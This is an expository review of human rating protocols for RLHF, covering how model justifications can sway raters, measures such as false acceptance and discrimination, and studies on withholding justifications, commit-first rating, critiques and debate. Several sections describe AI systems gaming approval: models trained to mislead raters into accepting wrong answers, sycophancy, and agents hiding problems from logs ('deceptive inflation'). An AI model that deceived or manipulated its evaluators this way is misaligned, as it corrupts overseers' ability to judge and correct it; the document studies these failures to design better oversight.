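# Rating protocols that limit persuasive influence on human evaluators

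## How ratings train a model, and what it means for a rater to be swayed

Companies train AI chatbots partly by paying raters to read a model's answers and say which ones are good. They then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters liked. This works as long as raters can recognise a good answer, but often they can't, because properly checking a page of legal reasoning or a few hundred lines of code may take hours and a rater usually has minutes. If a wrong answer that sounds right earns the same rating as a right answer, the training doesn't favour the right one.

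Approval gaming means getting higher ratings by influencing the rater's judgment without improving the answer. A model can do this without intending to, because training reinforces whatever earned high ratings, regardless of why. One way to reduce approval gaming is through the rating protocol, the rules that determine what a rater sees, in what order and with what help, and what judgment the rater records. A protocol may show or hide the model's explanation, ask for a score or a choice between two answers, and allow two minutes or two hours. Each of these choices affects how easily the model can sway the rater.

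### From a rating to a training signal

The standard way to train a language model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects human preferences and trains a reward model to predict them. Third, the developer has the language model write answers, scores each one with the reward model, and adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Human raters take part only in the second step. The reward model then replaces them, because having people read every answer produced in training would cost too much.

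In the most common setup a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks on a scale which is better and by how much. Developers typically reduce the mark to a single bit, so that one answer becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected". The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, *r*. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the gap between two scores:

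P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When answers A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that raters pick A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training raises the score of each chosen answer and lowers the score of each rejected one until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

The formula does not include correctness. Suppose raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time. A perfectly fitted reward model then scores the wrong answer one point higher, and the third step pushes the language model towards it. The reward model is working as intended, because it is trained to predict raters' choices. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong.

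Raters also favor features that have little to do with quality. Lambert lists several such preferences that pass from preference data into models, including those for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that open well. Developers can detect the preferences for length and formatting fairly easily. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, is harder to detect because few developers think to cover it in their instructions to raters. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training models on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness. The paper also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

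Developers also use training signals other than human ratings. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward correct answers directly. Language models also now supply many of the preference judgments that people used to give. Still, Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people remain essential at the frontier of what models can do. This is a problem because raters have the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones at that frontier.

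### Informing a rater and swaying one

An explanation is supposed to influence the person who reads it, so its influence is a problem only when it doesn't help the rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a rater accepts or rejects each answer, and someone else knows which answers are correct. The true acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. Discrimination is the difference, *a* − *f*. A perfect rater scores 1. A rater who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 0.

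Information widens the gap between how often raters accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Persuasion without information raises both acceptance rates and leaves the gap unchanged or narrows it. This distinction applies to a set of answers, and a single case can look like either information or persuasion.

If a model is asked whether 3,127 is a prime number, it can correctly answer "no" and explain that 53 × 59 = 3,127, which the rater can confirm with one multiplication. This clear explanation raises *a* but leaves *f* unchanged, because nobody can write a true explanation of this kind for a number that is prime.

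Now the model answers "yes" and explains that no prime up to the square root, about 55.9, divides 3,127. The method is sound and the writing is clear, but the claim is false because 53 divides 3,127. The explanation's effect depends on how much time the rater has. Someone who works through the sixteen candidates finds the error faster than they would have from a bare "yes", because they know from the explanation what to check. A rater with only thirty seconds sees a competent argument and accepts the answer. So clarity can raise or lower *f*, and a protocol that shows explanations without giving raters time to test them gets only the harmful effect.

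In the last version, the model answers "yes" and remarks that 3,127 is odd, that its digits sum to 13, that it doesn't end in 5, and that dividing it by 7, 11 or 13 leaves a remainder. Every statement is true, so the explanation would pass a line-by-line fact-check. But the same remarks, with a different digit sum, also fit 3,121, which is prime, so they can't help a rater tell the two numbers apart. They make "prime" sound more plausible for both numbers, so by the test of acceptance rates, the explanation sways the rater.

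*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses selective display mathematically. In its examples, an AI agent carries out tasks in a user's computer terminal, and the human evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can then earn more reward by hiding problems from the log than by avoiding them. The paper calls this "deceptive inflation" because the evaluator systematically overestimates the work. It also describes the opposite failure, "overjustification", in which the evaluator is too sceptical and the agent turns on verbose logging to avoid being underrated, even though the evaluator would rather not read the extra output after a success. A high *f* encourages inflation and a low *a* encourages unnecessary logging, so a protocol that makes raters suspicious of everything also distorts training.

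### Why accuracy alone cannot rank protocols

The natural way to compare two protocols is to count how often raters reach the correct verdict. If π is the share of correct answers among those rated,

accuracy = π*a* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*).

The first term is the number of correct answers that raters accept, and the second is the number of wrong answers that they reject. In this example, raters judge 100 answers, 70 of them correct, under two protocols with different acceptance rates. Fractional counts are averages.

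| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate, *a* | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False acceptance rate, *f* | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers accepted | 63 | 52.5 |
| Correct answers rejected | 7 | 17.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 7.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 22.5 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Discrimination, *a* − *f* | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The two protocols have the same accuracy, but raters accept 18 wrong answers under Protocol A and only 7.5 under Protocol B. Wrong answers make up 22% of all the answers they accept under A and 12.5% under B.

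The tie also depends on how many of the answers are correct. If the acceptance rates stay the same but only 30 of the 100 answers are correct, A's accuracy drops to 55% while B's stays at 75%. If 90 are correct, A's accuracy is 85% and B's is still 75%. A study on easy questions and a study on hard ones could therefore rank the same two protocols in opposite orders, even if the raters behaved identically in both.

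Training gives another reason to look at *a* and *f* separately. The share of answers that raters approve is π*a* + (1 − π)*f*, and a model can raise it by getting more answers right or by making its answers more acceptable. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises expected approval by *a* − *f*, which is 0.30 under Protocol A and 0.50 under B. This difference, called discrimination, therefore measures how strongly the protocol rewards correctness. Making wrong answers more convincing raises approval most on questions the model mostly gets wrong. Each point added to *f* raises approval by 0.3 points when 30% of answers are wrong and by 0.7 points when 70% are.

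*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the "agent score difference", which is the reward an AI earns by arguing for the true answer minus the reward it would earn by arguing for the false one. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that they can't easily check. The paper prefers this measure to judge accuracy, which it argues mixes up the merit of a protocol with the amount of information or intelligence that the protocol delivers to the judge. For a rater who only accepts or rejects, the counterpart of the agent score difference is *a* − *f*.

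Discrimination weighs both kinds of error equally, so a rater who accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones scores the same as a rater who accepts 60% and 10%. The second rater would probably be better for medical advice, and the first for recipes. Reporting both rates avoids this problem, but many studies report only accuracy.

### The founding measurement, and the dispute over it

For years, the case that approval gaming occurs was mostly theoretical or relied on models that researchers had deliberately steered towards deception. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure it with human raters, using what they described as a standard training pipeline. They separated three things that discussions of RLHF often conflate: whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater accepts it, and what score it receives from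 the automatic stand-in for the rater.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the question, the passage, and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to judge the answer. In programming, the model wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem, and raters had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write test cases and run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. The question-answering raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had started with 45 and 20 people,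 respectively, and dismissed the careless ones, including those who blindly agreed with the model.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. A "task-specific" one imitated human verdicts on answers with arguments, and a "general" one was trained on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they first observed raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The raters' later verdicts correlated more strongly with passing these two tests (0.59) than with the program's actual correctness (0.49).

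Training raised approval in all three settings and barely changed correctness. The raters got worse at their job:

| Setting | Rater error, before → after training | False acceptance, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

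The false acceptance rates cover only the subset of questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. Wen and colleagues also counted an "unsure" verdict as a rejection, so an error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice doesn't quite mean that raters did worse than chance.

The study does not report true acceptance, *a*, but it can be estimated from the approval and error rates. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming. If the share of correct answers stayed at about half in question answering and about a third in programming, *f* rose by roughly 22, 17 and 22 points respectively. Over the same training, *a* fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward, rose by about 2 with the general reward and did not change in programming. Nearly all the new approval went to wrong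 answers, which is swaying by the definition above. The task-specific result is worse, because raters also became less willing to accept correct answers.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Raters tried just as hard after the models were trained. Where they had three minutes, they still used all of it, and on programs they spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible people didn't drive the result, because between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the setting. With ten raters, though, the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and false acceptance rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

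In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that major bugs in the study's code may account for much of the effect. In question answering, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct, only for how their arguments sounded. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, and without the information needed to answer a question, it could do little except guess and argue well. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to assess the shortened passages, and it judged that some 86–88% of them lacked that information.

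Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setting with the full passage, a newer base model, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which looks fragile for reasons nobody has fully traced. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this choice.

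The critique seems right to dispute the most important claim, that ordinary training produces this behaviour unprompted, because the pipeline was not ordinary, at least in question answering. But the critique reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In programming, it found that roughly a third of the problem statements were missing their endings. This is a real defect, but the reward there came from running tests, so the worst fault of the question-answering setup doesn't arise.

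The critics' argument does not invalidate the human measurements. Paid, screened raters who could read the passage accepted between 65% and 70% of a trained model's wrong answers. Before the model was trained, they had accepted less than half of its wrong answers on the same questions. This is good evidence that text shaped by a bad reward can mislead attentive people, but poor evidence of how often today's training produces such text, especially since the models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

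The study offers little for protocol design beyond a baseline. Each task had one protocol, with one time limit and one kind of rater, and Wen and colleagues name rater ability and the form of the judgment as factors still to be varied. In question answering, every rater read the model's argument, so the results can't show what would have happened without it.

### What a protocol costs

Any protocol can reduce false acceptance to zero by having raters reject everything, so a fall in *f* means little without also knowing how often raters wrongly reject responses.

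The first drawback is that a protocol rejects some correct answers, the share 1 − *a*. In the worked example, Protocol B rejects 10.5 more wrong answers than Protocol A, but also 10.5 more correct ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the effect of accepting a wrong answer. In training, rejecting correct answers also does harm because it teaches the model to avoid good work or to pad it.

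Second, rating takes time. The programming raters in the study by Wen and colleagues took about nine minutes per program just to judge it right or wrong, and they still missed nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. A protocol that adds reading, such as a critique or a second argument, takes longer.

The third is money, which depends partly on time but also on expertise, recruitment and software. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 for a wrong verdict and $3 for a right one in question answering, and up to $9 per program. Lambert estimates that a relatively small commercial contract for preference data, delivered over about six weeks, costs around $500,000. He expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. At a fixed budget, a protocol that doubles the price of a judgment halves the number of judgments, and a reward model trained on half the data may predict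 raters less well. A more careful protocol is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh any such loss.

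## Judging the answer without its justification

If a model's arguments lead raters to accept wrong answers, as the question-answering results of Wen and colleagues suggest, a developer could hide the arguments from raters. This is one of the easiest changes to make to a rating protocol, since it gives raters less to read. Whether it works depends on how well raters can judge an answer on its own, and on many tasks they have very little ability to do so.

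### Three designs

Under *withholding*, the rater sees the question and the model's answer but never the justification. A justification is any text that supports the answer, such as an explanation, an argument or a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working that some models display before they answer).

Under *commit-first*, the rater records a verdict on the bare answer, then reads the justification and may change the verdict. The developer must choose which verdict to train on. Training on the initial verdict gives the model the same incentives as withholding the justification. If the developer uses the final verdict instead, a persuasive justification can again increase the reward, although a rater who has already taken a position may be harder to persuade. In a stricter version, the rater solves the problem before seeing the model's answer.

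Under *separate rating*, the rater reads both the answer and its justification and scores them separately. A rater who admires the justification can then give it credit without raising the answer's score. But the justification can still change what the rater believes about the answer. To prevent that, the developer has to assign the two ratings to different people and withhold the justification from whoever rates the answer.

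Rating answers and justifications separately also requires deciding what makes a justification good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility (the explanation seems coherent and understandable), utility (it helps the reader reach a goal, such as making a correct decision) and faithfulness (it reflects how the model actually reached its output). Raters can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but they can't observe faithfulness, and utility can be measured only by whether their verdicts improve. A general quality score will therefore mostly measure plausibility, and rewarding plausibility trains a model to be convincing.

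### The argument for withholding

The case for hiding justifications rests on four premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, whether or not it is correct.
2. A model has more freedom to change its justification than its answer.
3. Raters can tell right answers from wrong ones without the justification.
4. Reading the justification makes them worse at it.

The first premise follows from how reward models work. The second is plausible for questions with short answers. A multiple-choice question may have four possible answers, but a model can write any number of explanations for each, so most of its opportunity to persuade is in the explanation. The second premise is less plausible for essays or advice, where the answer's own tone, length and structure can sway the rater.

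The other two premises are harder to satisfy together. Hiding the explanation gains little for people who can judge the answer alone, because they often know enough to recognize a bad explanation. People who would be fooled by a bad explanation often can't judge the answer alone, so they have to guess when the explanation is hidden.

Whether a rater can check an answer without its justification also depends on the form of the question. If a model is asked for the prime factors of 3,127 and answers "53 and 59", the rater can check the answer by multiplying. If the model is instead asked whether 3,127 is prime and answers "no", the rater cannot do the same multiplication until someone supplies the factors.

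### Exam problems beyond the rater's reach

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared raters who saw justifications with raters who didn't. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

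Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw an explanation written by a second model, which was told to argue that the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The remaining groups saw the full reasoning trace, a short summary of the trace, or arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report accuracy and the true acceptance rate, *a*, which they call recall. Because half the answers were correct, accuracy equals (*a* + 1 − *f*) / 2, where *f* is the false acceptance rate. Therefore *f* = *a* + 1 − 2 × accuracy, which is 0.609 + 1 − 1.076 = 0.533 for the group that saw only the answers.

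| What participants saw | True acceptance, *a* | False acceptance, *f* | Accuracy | Discrimination, *a* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 0.08 |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% | 0.17 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% | 0.12 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.21 |

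The paper also lists acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by about a point at most.

As the top row shows, participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Withholding the justification protected them from persuasion but left them with almost no basis for judging the answer.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right from wrong. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. Supporting explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points but of correct answers by 14, and accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. An explanation that widens the gap between the two acceptance rates is informative as well as persuasive. Reasoning traces produced the same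 accuracy and discrimination as two-sided arguments. Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%, against 40.9% to 43.9% in the others). They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right from wrong from the answer alone.

An argument written to order, with no regard for the truth, can still carry information, possibly because a false answer is harder to argue for. The steps may not quite reach the stated result, or the explanation may turn vague at the crucial point, and some readers notice.

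The paper's phrase is defensible if "informative" means helping people catch more wrong answers, which may be the right standard for medical or legal questions. Supporting explanations don't meet that standard, and two-sided arguments did best, with a false acceptance rate of 47%. But summaries also meet it, narrowly, since people who read them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than people who saw only the answer.

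The sample is too small to settle the matter. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a 14-point difference in false acceptance between two groups. The 5-point rise with supporting explanations and the 6-point fall with two-sided arguments are both much smaller than that. The rise in true acceptance with supporting explanations or traces is at the edge of that margin. The real uncertainty is larger because each participant gave several of the verdicts.

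Before seeing the model's answer, participants also said how well they knew each problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged bare answers with 80% accuracy, compared with 47% both for those who thought they might solve the problem with more time and for those who said they couldn't solve it. These results rest on even smaller groups. In them, raters judged bare answers well only when they said they already knew the answer, which is when a developer least needs to help them judge.

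The other result concerns separate rating of the explanation. After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply that when participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they had accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted about 53% and 22%, so they were far better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Because the rating came after the verdict, some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe it. Either way, a developer who used such ratings to reward justifications would be rewarding those whose readers accepted correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

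### Measuring whether a justification helps

That study deliberately used participants who would struggle with the task. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested people who could mostly manage on their own, and proposed a measure of how well justifications help people check answers.

They call the measure balanced verifiability. It starts from a verdict on the bare answer. Depending on whether the answer is correct and whether the rater accepts it, each answer falls into one of four cells:

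| Cell | The answer is | Verdict on the bare answer | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | correct | accept | keeps the rater's acceptance |
| FN | correct | reject | wins the rater over |
| FP | wrong | accept | exposes the error |
| TN | wrong | reject | leaves the rater unpersuaded |

A rater then judges the answers with their justifications. For each cell, *v* is the share of these new verdicts that are right, and balanced verifiability is the plain average:

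v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_FP + v_TN)

Weighting the four cells equally prevents a rater from scoring well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. A rater who accepts every answer gets 1 in the two cells of correct answers and 0 in the other two, for an average of 0.5. If the four cells are the same size, discrimination with the justification is 2 × v_bal − 1, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to a discrimination of 0.5.

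However, a developer can't use balanced verifiability to decide whether to show raters justifications. Verdicts on the bare answers always score 0.5, because the cells are defined by whether those verdicts were right. Suppose raters judge 84% of bare answers correctly, and 80% in every cell once they read the justifications. Balanced verifiability is then 0.80, which looks like a large improvement on 0.5, even though the justifications lowered the raters' accuracy. The measure is better suited to comparing sets of justifications.

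The human part of the study tested something close to this example. Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a screening test and showed them solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight bare answers and eight answers with justifications, with no scratch paper or calculator and at most four minutes per problem. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. That gap is about four verdicts out of 152 of each kind, so the study gives no good evidence that justifications hurt accuracy. But there is also no sign that hiding them would have made these students less accurate.

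The rest of the results come from model judges, language models that stand in for human raters. When the judges had to answer immediately, they judged 55% of bare answers correctly, compared with 85% of answers with justifications. When they could first write out their own reasoning, they reached 85% on bare answers too, so reasoning for themselves helped them about as much as reading the model's reasoning.

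Zhu and colleagues also used model judges to test how justifications change as an open model, Tulu 3.1, goes through two stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On school arithmetic problems, justifications led the judges to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted after the first stage, but only 60% after the second. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent and so removes cues that help judges spot wrong ones. That would support hiding justifications from raters, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from model judges and the study did not isolate fluency.

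### Explanations that helped people catch errors

The strongest evidence against withholding the justification comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Every student saw an AI's suggested answers, six of them right and four wrong. A quarter saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that the model assigned to each option.

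| Support alongside the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations followed the AI more often when it was right and more often reached the correct answer anyway when it was wrong. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. If raters in training behaved like these students, hiding the explanations would lower their accuracy by 24 points.

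"Recovery" required students to pick the right option as well as reject the AI's wrong one. Some students may have rejected the AI's choice and then picked another wrong option, so the false acceptance rate was at most 52.5% with the explanations and at most 72.5% without them. False acceptance was probably lower with the explanations, but these upper limits don't prove it.

The other weakness is that only four of the ten suggested answers were wrong. The result for recovery therefore depends on four misleading explanations, and four others might have had a different effect. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Despite both problems, the gain in accuracy is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

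The earlier *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was less favourable to explanations, finding that they made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. The LSAT study took its expert explanations from that paper, and they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's.

### When justifications inform and when they only persuade

Cohen and colleagues found a different pattern in a similar experiment with visual puzzles, where participants had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. An AI's suggestion raised accuracy from about 25% to between 53% and 61%, but nothing added to the suggestion made a significant difference. Participants who saw explanations from a language model recovered from only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest figure of any group, though the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance.

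Cohen and colleagues suggest that one reason for the differing results may be that an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. They also point out that the experiments used different models and different explanations, so nobody can say which difference mattered.

Most of the evidence fits a more general version of their suggestion, that a justification helps when it points to something the rater can check with the time and materials available. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, usually in a short passage. If an explanation claims that an option contradicts the passage, the rater can reread the passage to check. Likewise, a rater can check proposed factors of 3,127 by multiplying them.

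Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied a task where such checking is impossible. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income, from a table of facts about the person. Everyone saw an AI's prediction. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations changed accuracy, but people who read them tended to follow the AI more. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase occurred when the AI was wrong.

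The explanations could hardly have helped participants judge the predictions better. They drew on the same table the participants could already see, and facts such as hours of study don't determine whether a student passes, so a writer can explain a wrong prediction as convincingly as a right one.

Results from the model judges used by Zhu and colleagues give some support to the same idea. When judges had wrongly accepted an answer, they corrected the mistake after seeing the justification 56% of the time on school arithmetic but only 29% of the time on a test of academic knowledge. Both figures are for answers by Llama 3.1, a small open model. Judges can check arithmetic line by line, but they need an outside source to check a claim about history or medicine. Rewriting the justifications to be simpler or better organised gave no consistent benefit, and it worsened results on the arithmetic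 problems for every model tested. Adding notes from a fact-checking model gave the judges new information to check and improved the scores on factual questions.

An argument can still mislead raters when they could in principle check it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters had the passage in front of them but little time to search it, and the trained model misled them. Its training had rewarded arguments that sounded convincing, whereas the explanations in the LSAT study had not been optimized to convince their readers.

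Marusich and colleagues found that only neutral explanations significantly increased how much people followed the AI, contrary to their prediction that people would follow it more as explanations became more persuasive. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, mainly slowed people down. A protocol that only filters out pushy wording would therefore miss the neutral explanations, which influenced people most.

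The length of an explanation may also mislead raters. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Showing raters the shortest justification may not solve this. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar with model judges, picking the shortest of five responses, and the effect on balanced verifiability ranged from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.10 depending on the model and the test. Choosing a shorter response can remove the step that contains the error along with some of the padding.

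### Committing to a verdict first

Commit-first protocols try to keep the information in a justification while giving the rater some protection against its influence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach along with other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In the commit-first version, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. These interventions reduced overreliance, meaning people followed wrong advice less often. Zhu and colleagues, however, place the study among those that reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate overall. This happens when people become more reluctant to accept any advice, so true acceptance falls along with false acceptance.

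A later experiment by Cohen and colleagues separated the steps more finely. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, which rose only after they saw the explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, about 34% of people's answers were correct both before and after the explanation, so it neither increased nor reduced errors among people who had already committed to an answer.

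The experiment doesn't show that the protocol provided this protection, because everyone who saw the explanation had committed to a judgment first. The explanations may have been useless for these puzzles, as they seemed to be in the larger study.

When a student's first answer in the experiment differed from the AI's, students with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and students with the highest confidence switched 36% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that resisting the AI's answer is useful only when the AI is wrong. A confident rater who has committed to a mistaken view may reject a correct answer, and a developer who trains on that verdict will teach the model to avoid that answer.

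Even so, commit-first has one advantage over withholding, because it lets a developer measure the justification's effect. If some questions have known answers, the developer can compare the two verdicts to see how much the justification changed *a* and *f* for these raters on this task, and could then decide whether to show justifications at all. However, raters must give a second verdict on every item, and some will stick to their first merely to be consistent, which makes justifications look less influential than they are.

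### What withholding costs

The studies above disagree about how much raters lose when a justification is hidden because their raters started from such different positions. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, mathematics students were about 3 points more accurate without the justification, a difference well within chance. In the study by Palod and colleagues, raters who saw only the answer accepted 15 fewer of every 100 correct answers than raters who also saw a reasoning trace, but only 2 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. In the LSAT study, students were 24 points less accurate without the model's explanations.

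The loss of discrimination also affects training, because discrimination is the extra reward the model gets for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On the exam problems, it was 0.21 when raters saw the reasoning trace and 0.08 when they saw only the answer. The raters who saw only answers were harder to sway, but their approval also rewarded the model much less for being correct. A developer would need many more ratings to get an equally clear training signal.

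Withholding the justification makes no sense for a mathematical proof, because the proof is the justification. Only the statement of the theorem would be left, and knowing that the theorem is true doesn't tell a rater whether the model proved it. Code is a mixed case. A rater can run a program without reading the model's description of it, and hiding a confident claim that "all edge cases are handled" may help. But if the model used a slower method to avoid losing data in a crash, a rater who can't see the reason may reject the better program.

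Advice is often the hardest kind of answer to judge without its justification. Whether someone should accept a job offer or stop taking a medicine depends on their circumstances, and the reasons show whether the model took these into account. Two answers may both recommend seeing a doctor, one because of a dangerous symptom and the other by default. A rater who sees only the recommendations has to score them equally.

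Withholding the justification also leaves it without any direct training signal. Users will still read the model's explanations, even though no rater has checked whether they are true. A developer can have other raters check the justifications for errors, but that loses the savings that made withholding attractive, and it requires raters who can find the errors.

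## Showing raters critiques and opposing arguments

Hiding a model's justification also hides anything in it that the rater could have checked. A protocol can instead show the justification alongside a critique or opposing argument. A rater who lacks the time or knowledge to find an error may still recognize one that someone else has found. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, the group that read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, although the difference could easily have been due to chance.

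### What the rater sees

A critique is text that points out possible flaws in an answer. The rater reads the question, the answer and the critique, then judges the answer. The critique can come from the model that wrote the answer, another model or a person, and it doesn't have to propose a different answer.

Suppose a model claims that 3,127 is prime and the rater has two minutes to check. A good critique would be that 53 × 59 = 3,127.

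With one-turn opposing arguments, the rater reads two texts written separately and chooses between them. For example, one text might be an argument that 3,127 is prime because no prime up to its square root divides it, while the other gives its two factors.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers over several turns, and in some versions the rater can question them. The system arguing for "prime" now has to respond to the factors, and the rater can see whether it addresses them.

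In a consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the rater may question it. If the consultant argues that a number divisible by 53 is prime, the rater won't hear about that factor without thinking to ask about 53, and the consultant can then falsely claim that dividing by 53 leaves a remainder. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, much like when a rater reads a model's answer together with its justification.

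### Why criticism should favour the truth

The argument for debate goes back to *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the idea that finding a flaw in a false statement may often be easier than verifying a true one. A critic can defeat the case for a falsehood by refuting any one part of it.

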